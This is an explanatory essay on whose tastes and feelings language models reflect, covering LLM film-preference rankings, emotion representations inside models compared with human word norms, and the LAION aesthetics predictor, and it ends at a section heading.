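Each question listed two films with their years of release, followed by "Which of these two films do you prefer?", and the model could answer only "A" or "B". The films appeared in random order in case a model favoured whichever came first. Each model answered 4,000 questions in each of five runs, or 20,000 in total. Early questions covered all the films. Later ones mostly paired films that had done about equally well so far, because a pairing with a predictable winner adds little information.

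### How choices become strengths

The researchers turned the choices into one score per film with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each film $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$, and the chance that the model prefers film $i$ to film $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

A film of strength 3 should beat a film of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Strengths of 30 and 10 would give the same chance, since only the ratio matters. If we write $\lambda_i = \log \pi_i$, the formula becomes $\sigma(\lambda_i - \lambda_j)$, which Kumar and colleagues used to compare items.

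To find the strengths, a computer looks for values at which every film's expected number of wins equals its actual number $w_i$:

$$w_i = \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\,\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of times films $i$ and $j$ were compared. The computer starts from a guess, raises the strength of films that won more often than expected, lowers it for those that won less often, and repeats until the values settle. A film that wins half its comparisons against strong films therefore ends up stronger than one that wins half against weak films. An undefeated film would get an infinite strength, so Jee and Shaw added small artificial counts to prevent this.

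A single strength per film only makes sense if the choices are roughly consistent. If a model prefers *Yojimbo* to *Cars 2*, *Cars 2* to *The Godfather* and *The Godfather* to *Yojimbo*, no set of strengths can reproduce all three choices. Depending on the model, between 3.8% and 12.7% of the sets of three films formed such a circle, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin toss. The rankings also changed little between runs, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.93.

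### What the models chose

The table shows how often the first-named group won when films from two groups met.

| Company | Model | Acclaimed films against hits | Acclaimed hits against acclaimed films | Acclaimed hits against hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 87.8% | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Nano | 70.3% | 60.8% | 89.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 48.2% | 91.4% |
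| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.6% | 50.6% | 79.9% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | 84.1% | 41.2% | 89.0% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 3.2 | 77.1% | 58.6% | 89.7% |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Plus | 79.7% | 41.9% | 85.2% |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Turbo | 66.3% | 46.3% | 76.6% |

Acclaimed films beat box-office hits in every model, although the hits had about twelve times as many IMDb votes. If the preference depended only on how much a film is discussed, the hits would have won. The percentages might differ somewhat for randomly chosen pairs, because the later questions favoured pairs of closely matched films.

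The five films with the highest scores across all models were *Spirited Away*, *The Godfather*, *Portrait of a Lady on Fire*, *Pather Panchali* and *Yojimbo*. Only the first two are also commercial hits. The bottom five included *The Angry Birds Movie* and *Cars 2*, but also an acclaimed Brazilian film, *Twenty Years Later*, which may appear in training data mainly under its Portuguese title, *Cabra Marcado para Morrer*.

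Jee and Shaw expected the models to prefer acclaimed box-office hits to films with critical acclaim alone, but only some did. The paper treats shares below 50% for the acclaimed hits, such as Mistral Large 3's 41.2%, as not statistically significant, probably because it tested only whether those hits had an advantage. If the pairs were spread evenly, each model would have made about 3,200 such comparisons, and 41.2% of 3,200 is far from an even split. At least two of the larger models therefore seem to prefer acclaimed films that were not hits.

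In each company's pair, the larger model chose acclaimed films more often, by 7 to 17.5 percentage points. One explanation is that small models know too little about obscure films to choose them. If that were the only reason, larger models should choose acclaimed hits over other hits no more often than small ones do, because even small models were trained on plenty of text about films like *The Godfather*. This holds for OpenAI and Mistral, where the rate for acclaimed hits changed by less than one point. For Anthropic and Alibaba it rose by 11.5 and 8.5 points, so something besides knowledge of obscure films must differ between their models. Larger models may also have been trained differently after they learned from text, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of size.

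### Visibility and audience ratings

Fame, age and quality could all influence a model's choice, so Jee and Shaw used regression, which estimates how much one factor matters when others stay the same. They measured each film's strength in standard deviations and compared acclaimed films and box-office hits with films that were both. Then they added controls one at a time: the period of release, the number of IMDb votes (a measure of public visibility) and the IMDb rating.

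| Controls | Acclaimed films, compared with acclaimed hits | Hits, compared with acclaimed hits |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.22 | −1.19 |
| Period | −0.14 | −1.14 |
| Period and votes | +0.64 | −0.80 |
| Period, votes and rating | +0.55 | −0.15 |

When the equation includes vote counts, acclaimed films go from slightly behind the acclaimed hits to well ahead. Each unit of the natural logarithm of the vote count then adds 0.235 to a film's expected strength. The typical acclaimed hit has 47 times as many votes as the typical acclaimed film, which adds about 0.9 to its expected strength (0.235 × ln 47). The acclaimed films trail by much less than that, so the equation predicts that they would be ahead if both groups had the same number of votes. However, few acclaimed films are likely to have anywhere near a million votes, so this prediction extrapolates to films that hardly exist.

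Jee and Shaw suggest several explanations for the reversal. Commercial success may add nothing once critics have praised a film. The training data may contain too little about obscure films for models to rank them as highly as their reviews justify. More speculatively, commercial success might count against an acclaimed film, as it does for people who define their taste by what they reject. The experiment measured only choices between films, so it can't show whether a model is drawn to one film or put off by the other.

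The gap in strength between acclaimed films and hits (the left-hand column minus the right) is 0.97 without controls. It widens to 1.44 after controlling for period and votes, then roughly halves to 0.70 when the rating is added. Audience ratings therefore explain much of the hits' poor showing, and one extra point on IMDb goes with an extra 0.71 in strength. Acclaimed films still have greater strength than hits with the same audience rating.

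The regression treats its 1,600 data points as independent, but they are scores for the same 200 films from eight models that tend to agree. If the models agreed completely, the true standard errors would be about 2.8 (the square root of eight) times the reported ones. The acclaimed films' advantage of 0.55 would still be statistically significant with those larger errors, but the hits' remaining deficit of 0.15 would not.

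### Whether this departs from majority taste

Box-office revenue is a poor measure of what most people like. People buy tickets before they have seen the film, and revenue also depends on advertising and on how many cinemas show it. IMDb users, who have usually seen what they rate, gave the acclaimed films a higher median rating than the hits. The models also favor the acclaimed films, so they agree with the audience on that measure. But people who seek out a Bengali drama from 1955 probably like that kind of film already, so we can't infer from their ratings what everyone else would think of it.

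Jee and Shaw did not put the same pairs of films to a representative sample of people, so nobody knows how often the models' choices would match the majority's. Such a survey would also have to account for people who have seen only one of the two films. Many of them would presumably pick the one they know, so the majority's choice would partly reflect familiarity.

The groups also differ in age and language. Of the 80 acclaimed films, 46 came out before 1980 and only 12 are in English, while 61 of the hits came out after 2000 and 69 are in English. The regressions control for period but not for language, so a preference for foreign-language films could be mistaken for a preference for acclaimed ones. However, the acclaimed hits are similar to the hits in both respects, with 37 of the 40 in English and 33 dating from 1980 or later, and they still won at least 76.6% of the comparisons with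 them. They also have higher audience ratings than the hits, so critical acclaim may not be the only reason they won.

Recent films are also at a disadvantage, because a ranking built from decades of critics' lists has had little time to include them. *The Fantastic Four: First Steps*, one of the five lowest-ranked films, came out in 2025. Critics may later admire some of the "hits", though probably not enough of them to change the result.

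If models do prefer critics' choices, the reason may be who writes about which films. Jee and Shaw cite British survey research which found that arthouse audiences are largely professionals and university graduates. The same people probably write much of the text about such films. The preference could also come from later training, in which annotators judge a model's answers. Either way, it would reflect the taste of a fairly small, educated group rather than majority opinion, which Kumar and colleagues described as the best case.

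### Forced choices and ordinary answers

People seldom ask a chatbot to answer "A" or "B". In ordinary use, a model may answer that it has no preferences or that both films have merits. *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models usually did not name the country with the best music, but did rate each country's music on qualities such as creativity. A forced choice avoids such refusals, so it can reveal a leaning that users rarely see.

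However, open questions also produce strong favourites. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a tree." In 28 of 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. In three open models, fine-tuning on example responses produced the largest shift towards the common answers, which suggests that later training can narrow what a model picks.

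A similar pattern appears with books. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier asked 65 models everyday questions. Asked for a book that would change the user's life, they named Viktor Frankl's *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time. Like the acclaimed hits among the films, the book is both a bestseller and widely admired, so we can't tell from this answer whether sales or prestige matters more.

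### What happens when the question is about a recommendation

Jee and Shaw tested other wordings on the four larger models. Asking which film the model "likes more" or which is "closer to your taste" gave similar rankings to asking which it prefers, with average correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. When they asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, the correlation with the preference rankings fell to between 0.26 and 0.31.

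In Lasersohn's terms, the new wording specifies a judge, the "general audience" that has to enjoy the film. "Which do you prefer?" leaves open whose taste counts, and the models answered it much as a critic might. The low correlation means that many films change places, but the paper does not report which ones rise. The hits may do better, or the acclaimed hits may overtake the more obscure films. The data are public, so others could calculate the win rates for each group.

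For developers, this means that a model's stated preferences are a poor guide to what it will recommend. A model that favours critics' films when asked one kind of question may not favour them when a service asks it for something with broad appeal. Many real requests fall between these two kinds. Someone who asks "What's worth watching tonight?" might want an evaluation or just an enjoyable evening, and no one has tested which ranking this question would produce.

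Most research on recommendations has looked at popularity bias, the tendency to recommend popular items over lesser-known ones that would suit the user. In *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lists of books, films or music that a user liked and asked for 50 more. GPT-4 matched or surpassed conventional recommendation systems while balancing novelty and diversity. For users with little history, both models did better than those systems on accuracy and novelty. Both models are old, however, and the researchers ignored any recommendation outside their catalogue, which leaves out some of what a user would have seen.

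Other evidence suggests that models favour the mainstream. In one test in *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025), items of below-average popularity made up 40.0% of the models' wrong predictions but only 15.4% of the correct ones. In a second test the figures were much closer, at 44.5% and 38.6%. These results show that models are worse at predicting people's choices when those choices are unusual. This is a different problem from recommending popular items too often, though a user with unusual taste could experience both.

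Outside the arts, University of Waterloo researchers tested 11 models on topics such as cars, recipes and home heating. The models favoured what was common or already in place, approving 70% of existing plans but only 34% of new ones, according to the university's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026). This is closer to a preference for the familiar than to a critic's taste.

Music recommendations fit neither pattern neatly. Torregano (2026), in *What do AIs think about when we talk to them about music…*, gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity a 150-item questionnaire. Their recommendations strongly favoured established rock acts such as the Rolling Stones, Queen and Nirvana over rap, contemporary French-speaking artists and classical music. Rap is popular and classical music is prestigious, so neither quality alone explains the preference. The favoured acts have had both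 large sales and decades of admiring coverage.

None of these studies varied popularity and critical acclaim separately in recommendations, as Jee and Shaw did for preferences. A film service could do so with its own catalogue and the exact wording it uses in requests to the model. It could also tell the model who the film is for. "A general audience" would be a poor default, because it replaces the critic's taste with a guess about the average viewer's, and someone who loves *Yojimbo* may want neither.

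## The feelings that models attach to words

Jee and Shaw could compare models with critics and audiences because both groups leave public records. For the feelings that words evoke, the closest equivalent is a word norm, the average of many people's ratings of a word. Psychologists use norms to choose words for experiments, and programmers use them to estimate the mood of a text. Researchers who find representations of emotion inside language models usually compare them with norms too.

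Most norms cover valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to excited. A word can be high on one and low on the other. "Relaxing" describes a calm state and "excited" an aroused one, but their average valence is almost the same, at 8.19 and 8.11 on a scale from 1 to 9.

### How psychologists average feelings

Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013), in *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, paid US residents 75 cents to rate about 350 words on a single scale. They asked raters to report how they felt while reading each word and to give their first reaction, so each rater judged from their own point of view. About 60% of the 1,827 people whose ratings they kept were women, and 77% were 40 or younger. Most words received between 18 and 30 ratings per scale.

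Individual ratings varied widely. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one person's rating and the average, was 1.68 points for valence and 2.30 for arousal. For a word with an average arousal of 4, ratings of 2 and 6 would be unremarkable. People agreed more about very pleasant or very unpleasant words than about neutral ones. They disagreed more about swear words, taboo words and sexual terms than about other words with the same average rating.

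The published figures probably understate the disagreement, because the researchers removed some of it. They reversed a person's ratings if these correlated negatively with the average, which affected about 9% of the data. Many of these people had probably misread the scale, on which 1 originally meant "happy", since their answers implied that "jail" made them very happy. The researchers then dropped anyone whose ratings still had a correlation below 0.10 with the averages. After the cleaning, 95% of the valence ratings and 89% of the arousal ratings remained. The cutoff is a reasonable way to catch careless raters, but it also excludes careful raters whose feelings are only weakly related to the average.

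The table compares the average ratings of different groups and shows how closely the groups' ratings of individual words correlated.

| Groups | Average valence | Average arousal | Correlation for valence | Correlation for arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men / women | 5.13 / 5.00 | 4.38 / 4.10 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Under 30 / 30 and over | 5.10 / 5.04 | 4.31 / 4.13 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| More / less education | 5.10 / 5.04 | 4.28 / 4.14 | 0.83 | 0.47 |

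The averages differ by less than 0.3 points. (The figures here come from the paper's table; its text gives the education differences in the opposite direction.) The low correlations for arousal are weak evidence that men and women, for example, find different words exciting, because splitting the raters leaves only about a dozen ratings per word in each group, and averages of so few ratings are unstable.

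A rough calculation suggests that most of the apparent disagreement between demographic groups is disagreement between individuals. Warriner and colleagues report a split-half reliability, which measures how well two random halves of the raters agree, of 0.914 for valence and 0.689 for arousal. Such figures usually include a correction for the smaller size of each half. If these do, the uncorrected correlation is $r = R/(2-R)$, where $R$ is the reported reliability, or about 0.84 for valence and 0.53 for arousal. These values are barely higher than the correlations between the demographic groups.

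Groups differ in how they rate some topics. Men tended to give weapons, taboo words and sexual terms higher ratings than women did, for both valence and arousal. The evidence for differences on single words is weak. In most comparisons, fewer than 100 of the 13,915 words showed a significant difference, when about 139 would be expected to by chance. Warriner and colleagues conclude that the overall averages are valid unless there is already a reason to expect group differences. However, a typical word had valence ratings from about 8 men and 13 women, so the men's and women's averages would have to differ by about two points to count as significant, and a difference of one point could easily go undetected.

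The NRC VAD Lexicon is a later, larger set of norms that covers more than 20,000 words. *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018) describes the lexicon and reports statistically significant differences between demographic groups. Researchers now test language models against both sets of norms, usually using one average per word.

### Finding an emotion inside a model

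An emotion direction, or emotion vector, is an attribute direction for a feeling such as sadness. To find one, researchers need examples of sad text. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had the model write its own. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four steps:

1. They asked Claude for short stories in which a character feels a particular emotion, and told it not to name the emotion. There were 171 emotions, 100 topics and 12 stories for each combination, or about 205,000 stories.
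2. They ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers that it computes for each token (a word or part of a word). They averaged these from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. For each emotion, they averaged the results over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. This leaves what distinguishes sad stories, for example, from emotional stories in general.
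4. They took a set of emotionally neutral texts, found the main directions in which the activations for those texts varied, and removed these directions from the emotion vectors.

If there were only two neutral directions, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, at right angles and each of length one, the last step would be

$$\mathbf{s}_{\text{final}} = \mathbf{s} - (\mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{a} - (\mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{b})\,\mathbf{b}$$

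where $\mathbf{s}$ is the vector for sadness, for example, after step 3. Each dot product measures how much of $\mathbf{s}$ lies along a neutral direction, and the formula subtracts that much. With more neutral directions, there is one more subtraction for each.

The researchers then looked for the directions along which the 171 vectors differed most. The first accounted for 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene emotions from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in an earlier study of people, positions along the first direction correlated with human valence ratings at 0.81, and positions along the second correlated with human arousal ratings at 0.66.

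The matches are close, but the 45 items are names of emotions, and people rarely disagree about whether joy is more pleasant than fear. Warriner and colleagues' raters disagreed mostly about other kinds of words, such as swear words and sexual terms. A model could arrange the emotions as people do and still represent only one group's reaction to the word "gun".

A viewpoint can also enter through the stories. The researchers read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the intended feeling was there, but no panel of outside readers labelled them. The "grief" direction is therefore based on how Claude writes about grief. If the mourners in Claude's stories usually weep quietly, the direction may respond less to a story about a family that mourns with music and loud argument.

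The emotions a model associates with words could affect what it does as well as how it interprets text. In one experiment, researchers added an emotion vector to the model's activations while it read descriptions of activities, then asked which activities it preferred. The "blissful" vector increased the model's preference for the activities, and the "hostile" vector reduced it. The researchers stress that such effects do not imply that the model feels anything.

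Much of the layout may come from which words tend to appear together. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with older word embeddings that give each word one fixed vector. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another model had written from the same instructions, covering 12 emotions. Barenholtz represented each story as the average of its words' vectors, ignoring word order. This crude method picked the right emotion for 41% to 51% of new stories, compared with about 8% for guessing. Even directions built only from the names of the emotions were right 28% to 33% of the time.

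Word averages can't explain everything that Sofroniew and colleagues found. In one test, a user reports taking Tylenol and feeling great, and only the dose varies. The "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000, so its activity depended on what the number meant. But if fixed word vectors can already separate the emotions, finding emotion directions in a model mainly confirms that it has learned how people write about feelings. People who write more, or whose writing gets into the training data more often, will have more influence on what the model learns.

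### Replications in open models

Three other groups looked for the same layout in models that anyone can download. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the story method with Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using nine stories per emotion. Each model read its own stories and the other's. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, used internet comments instead of stories. They fitted a valence direction and an arousal direction to the model's own ratings of 27 emotion names, then used these directions to score 44,728 words from the newer version of Mohammad's lexicon. The table gives the highest correlation with human averages in each case.

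| Study | Model | Items compared | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 emotions | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Up to 171 emotions | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Up to 171 emotions | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | 44,728 words | 0.71 | 0.23 |

Valence results are consistently good across models and methods, but arousal results are not. The arousal figures for Gemma and Apertus come from stories that Gemma wrote. With Apertus's stories, neither model scored above 0.21, so a model's measured "arousal" depends partly on which model wrote the stories. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity. The figures for the open models are also the best from dozens of layers, so a typical layer would do worse.

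Noise in the human ratings lowers the arousal figures, but not by enough to explain why they are so low. Warriner and colleagues' arousal ratings have a reliability of 0.69, so even a perfect predictor of the true average would correlate with them at about $\sqrt{0.69} = 0.83$. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on the situation, which a single word doesn't supply.

The third group's procedure removed almost all disagreement. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) used GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,009 English Reddit comments that 82 raters labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". They kept only comments with a single label on which several raters agreed. To map the emotions, they then kept only the comments that the model itself had labelled correctly, about 19% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Mistral-7B. The maps matched human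 valence and arousal ratings significantly better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. This is good evidence about comments whose emotion is clear to both the raters and the model, but comments that readers interpret differently had no effect on the maps.

These comparisons use one average rating for each item, which hides any split among the raters. Even a perfect correlation therefore wouldn't show whether a model represents minority readings. A low correlation wouldn't show this either, since the model might be following a minority.

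The model may also represent minority readings elsewhere in its activations, where nobody has looked for them. Warriner and colleagues' data include separate averages for men and women, older and younger people, and people with more and less education. A first test could check whether anything in a model's activations predicts the difference between two groups' averages, starting with taboo words and words for weapons. Researchers would probably have to collect more ratings first, because differences between such small groups are mostly noise.

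### English and Chinese

Some emotion words, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit* (the feeling of being alone in the woods), have no close equivalent in other languages. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give this example in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, but their experiment looked at what English and Chinese have in common inside versions of Gemma and Llama. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the models' activations into thousands of simpler features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. For 26 emotions in each language, they collected the features that related words activated.

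They then used these features to predict average human ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. The features that appeared in both languages' emotion sets predicted the ratings about as well as all the features together, and clearly better than features in neither set. A predictor trained on one language still worked on the other, but less accurately. Valence was again easier to predict than arousal.

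The models therefore seem to represent some emotional meaning that the languages share and some that is particular to each. The drop in accuracy doesn't show how much of the difference between languages is cultural, because translation, differences between the two sets of ratings and the models' weaker knowledge of Chinese could all lower accuracy too. The experiment also treats the speakers of each language as one group, although English speakers in Lagos and Los Angeles may react differently to the same word.

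Warriner and colleagues' arousal ratings correlated with those from Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese studies at 0.58 to 0.69, higher than the correlations between men and women or young and old within their own study. The comparisons between languages used averages from all the raters, while those between groups used about half as many ratings per word. Averages of fewer ratings are noisier, which lowers correlations, so the figures don't show that people agree more across languages than across gender or age.

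### The emotional tone of two political groups

A model can agree with people about single words and still write about a topic with different feelings from theirs. In *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, He, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared 36 models with liberal and conservative Twitter users in the United States. They inferred each user's politics from the news outlets that the user shared. The users' tweets were about COVID-19 and abortion, and the researchers had each model write 2,000 tweets on each of many subtopics, such as mask mandates.

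A classifier scored all the tweets for 11 emotions, including anger, fear and optimism. The researchers called the similarity in tone between a model $f$ and a group $g$ their affective alignment:

$$S(f, g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(1 - \mathrm{JSD}\bigl(\hat{D}(t_i), D(t_i)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $\hat{D}(t_i)$ is the mix of emotions in the model's tweets on topic $t_i$, $D(t_i)$ is the mix in the group's tweets, and $n$ is the number of topics. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes that share no emotions. Before comparing the mixes, the researchers adjusted them so that confusing joy with love added less to the distance than confusing joy with anger.

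Nearly all the models were further from both liberals and conservatives than the two groups were from each other. On COVID-19, every model was closer to the liberals, but on abortion there was no significant difference. He and colleagues suggest that liberals dominated online discussion of the pandemic, whereas both sides have written about abortion for decades. When they asked the models to write as a liberal or a conservative, 8 of the 12 models trained to follow instructions moved closer to the tone of the group they were asked to imitate on COVID-19, but the liberal tilt remained.

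These models are old, with GPT-3.5 among the more advanced, so the size of the gap may be different in current ones. Part of the gap may also come from the genre the models write in. A model asked to "Share your thoughts on [topic] in a tweet" may write something more like a public-health poster than an angry reply, in which case its tone doesn't reflect the majority of either group.

The classifier also reflects the judgments of the people who labelled its training data. If they mistook conservative users' humour for anger, the measurement would overstate how angry those users were.

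### Who labelled GoEmotions

GoEmotions shows how much labellers can differ from the people whose feelings they label. Its comments come from Reddit, where many users are American, but its 82 raters were reportedly native English speakers from India. The two groups may differ in slang, humour and the politeness they expect from strangers. For example, "bless your heart" is often an insult in the American South, and a reader who doesn't know this could reasonably label it "caring".

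Whether such a label is a mistake depends on what it should record. If it should record what the writer felt, there is a correct answer, and the reader who chose "caring" got it wrong. If it should record how the comment makes people feel, the reader's answer is correct for that reader, and the developer needs raters who resemble the people who will use the system.

Agreement among the raters doesn't solve this problem, since people from the same place may misread a comment in the same way. Some of the comments that Choi and Weber kept because several raters agreed could therefore be mislabeled. One way to check would be to have people from the writers' own communities relabel a sample and see which emotion labels change most.

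### Models that rate words in place of people

Psychologists have begun to ask models for ratings when human ones would cost too much. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, gave eight models the questions from two sets of norms. One set, the Glasgow norms, covers valence, arousal and five other qualities for 5,553 words. For each word, they recorded the probability that the model gave to every point on the scale and calculated the average

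$$\hat{r} = \sum_{k} k\,p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of answer $k$. GPT-4o and its smaller version came closest to the human averages overall. Results for the senses were weaker, and some models made strange errors. People rated their experience of "lemon" through taste at 4.45 out of 5, and GPT-4o's figure was 4.49, but Gemma-2-9B's was 0.01.

The probabilities $p_k$ form a distribution, so researchers could compare them with the share of people who gave each answer. Conde and colleagues compared only the averages. If people split 60/40 between two answers for a word, a model might give those answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. But the probabilities could also reflect the model's uncertainty about the usual answer, in which case they would be spread out for obscure words rather than divisive ones.

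Researchers usually discard the spread in a model's answers. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, explain that the usual practice is to take either the model's most likely answer or the weighted average, which gives one number per word. In their example, word familiarity, the correlation with human ratings was 0.8, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.9. They also warn that the human norms may have been in the model's training data, in which case a high correlation could partly reflect memorization of the published averages.

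### Closer to everyone, but less varied

Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, tested the spread directly, using word associations instead of ratings. The human data came from a large online study in which people gave the first three words that came to mind for a cue. Durstewitz gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the same task 20 times for each of 25 sensitive concepts related to violence, discrimination, mental health and technology.

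Each set of three answers became a sentence of the form "[cue] is associated with [first], [second], and [third]". A separate model turned the sentence into an embedding of length one. The distance between the answers of $i$ and $j$ to concept $b$ is

$$\delta_{ijb} = \frac{1 - \mathbf{v}_{ib} \cdot \mathbf{v}_{jb}}{2}$$

which is 0 for identical embeddings and grows as the answers diverge.

For 22 of the 25 concepts, the model's answers were closer to people's answers, on average, than people's were to one another. The exceptions were "suicide", where the model was further away, and "gender" and "addiction", where the difference was not significant. Any answer near the middle of people's answers would also be closer to them than they are to one another, even if nobody gave it, so this result doesn't show that the model represents people unusually well. Suppose the average of all the people's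 embeddings has length $m$, which is below 1 whenever people differ. On average, two random people's answers are then $(1 - m^2)/2$ apart, while an answer that points in the same direction as the average embedding is $(1 - m)/2$ from a person's. If $m$ is 0.8, the distances are 0.18 and 0.10.

Durstewitz therefore also compared how much the distances varied. The standard deviation averaged 0.042 for distances between people and 0.012 for distances between the model's repeated answers, a ratio of about 3.4, and it was lower for the model on all 25 concepts. So the model may cluster near the human average without reproducing the variety around it. Durstewitz suggests that training on human feedback pulls models towards averaged preferences.

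The measure has a weakness, because it describes how much the distances vary, not how large they are. If 20 answers were all equally far apart, the standard deviation of their distances would be zero, even though the answers were diverse. The average distance between the model's own answers would measure variety more directly. The setup also favours uniformity, because asking one model the same question 20 times is more like asking one person 20 times than asking 20 people. A fairer test would use several models, or give the model a different person to imitate each time.

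Some of the missing variety reflects real differences between people. In another part of the study, Durstewitz found that people of similar ages gave more similar associations for 10 of 25 social and economic concepts, including "ethnicity", "education" and "society". The correlations were small (about 0.20 or less), but a model that gives everyone the central answer would lose these generational differences along with the careless answers.

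### What follows for classifiers and research

Companies use emotion classifiers to sort customer messages, monitor public opinion and look for signs of distress. If developers test a classifier only on text whose labels people agree on, they will probably overestimate how well it handles text that people read differently. They could report its accuracy separately for contested messages and for groups of readers, and keep each rater's labels for training. They should be cautious even about average ratings of arousal, since models predict arousal less well than valence and people agree on it less.

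Whether a model can replace human raters depends on what the researcher needs. A model's estimate of the average rating is probably good enough for choosing 50 neutral words for a memory experiment, once the researcher has checked a sample against human ratings. It would not be good enough for a study of how men and women react to violent language, because a single average combines men's and women's ratings.

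Too little variation in a model's ratings can also distort the planning of an experiment. Suppose two kinds of word differ by 0.6 points in average valence, and people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8. The difference is then a third of a standard deviation, and detecting it in a comparison of two groups of people takes about 140 participants per group at the usual standards of significance and power. If a model gives the right averages but only a third of the spread, the same difference looks like a full standard deviation, which would take only about 17 per group to detect. A researcher who relied on that figure would probably miss a real effect.

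## The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor: whose taste filtered the images

Psychologists use average ratings of words mainly to choose material for experiments, while makers of image generators have used average ratings of pictures to choose training data. Image generators train on captioned pictures, and the web supplies billions of them, including blurred snapshots and scanned forms. There are too many for people to look through, so developers used a program to score each picture for beauty and kept those above a cut-off.

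The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a widely used program of this kind. It comes from LAION, a non-profit that a German schoolteacher founded in 2021. LAION's main dataset, LAION-5B, holds 5.86 billion image-caption pairs. Schuhmann (2022) announced the predictor in *LAION-AESTHETICS* and reported that the makers of Stable Diffusion V1, an early image generator, had trained their model on images that the predictor scored 5 or more out of 10. Researchers also use the predictor to grade generated images.

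Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, asked whose taste these scores represent. They examined the scores of about 1.2 billion web images and 330,000 artworks, and used code, datasets, blog posts and an unlisted video to reconstruct how LAION made the predictor.

### From an image to a score

The predictor works on the output of CLIP, an OpenAI model that embeds images and text in the same space. CLIP learned to place an image near its caption, so a photo of a dog lies close to the words "a photo of a dog". The version LAION used represents each image as 768 numbers. The predictor receives only these numbers, so any detail they don't capture can't affect the score.

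The predictor's code survives in a toolkit for measuring image quality, as IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*. It has five layers. The first expands the embedding from 768 numbers to 1,024, and the others reduce it to 128, 64, 16 and finally one. Neural networks normally apply a nonlinear function between layers, but the code has these functions switched off. Each layer then only multiplies and adds, and five such layers in a row do no more than a single one could:

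$$s = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{e} + b$$

Here $\mathbf{e}$ is the image's embedding, scaled to length one, $\mathbf{w}$ is a fixed list of 768 weights and $b$ is a constant. The predictor is therefore an attribute direction, like the ones that order foods by sweetness. It applies the same weights to every image, so blur can't raise the score of a picture of a dancer and lower that of a passport photo unless CLIP already represents those combinations separately.

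Schuhmann also tried networks with the nonlinear functions, and some predicted the ratings slightly better. He kept the linear one because its ranking of LAION-5B looked best "in our subjective view". The difference in error was small, so this choice probably mattered less than the choice of ratings, but he followed his own judgment over the raters' answers where the two conflicted.

LAION used the predictor to score the 2.37 billion images in LAION-5B with English captions, and published subsets with different cut-offs.

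| Lowest score kept | Images kept | Share of the English images |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Raising the cut-off from 5 to 6 removes 98% of the images that pass the lower cut-off. Most of the audit by Taylor and colleagues concerns the 6.5 cut-off, which researchers often use to choose images for fine-tuning generators and to define a "high-quality" picture. Stable Diffusion V1 was trained on a subset almost a thousand times larger, so a bias among images above 6.5 may have been much weaker in its training data.

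### Whose ratings the predictor learned

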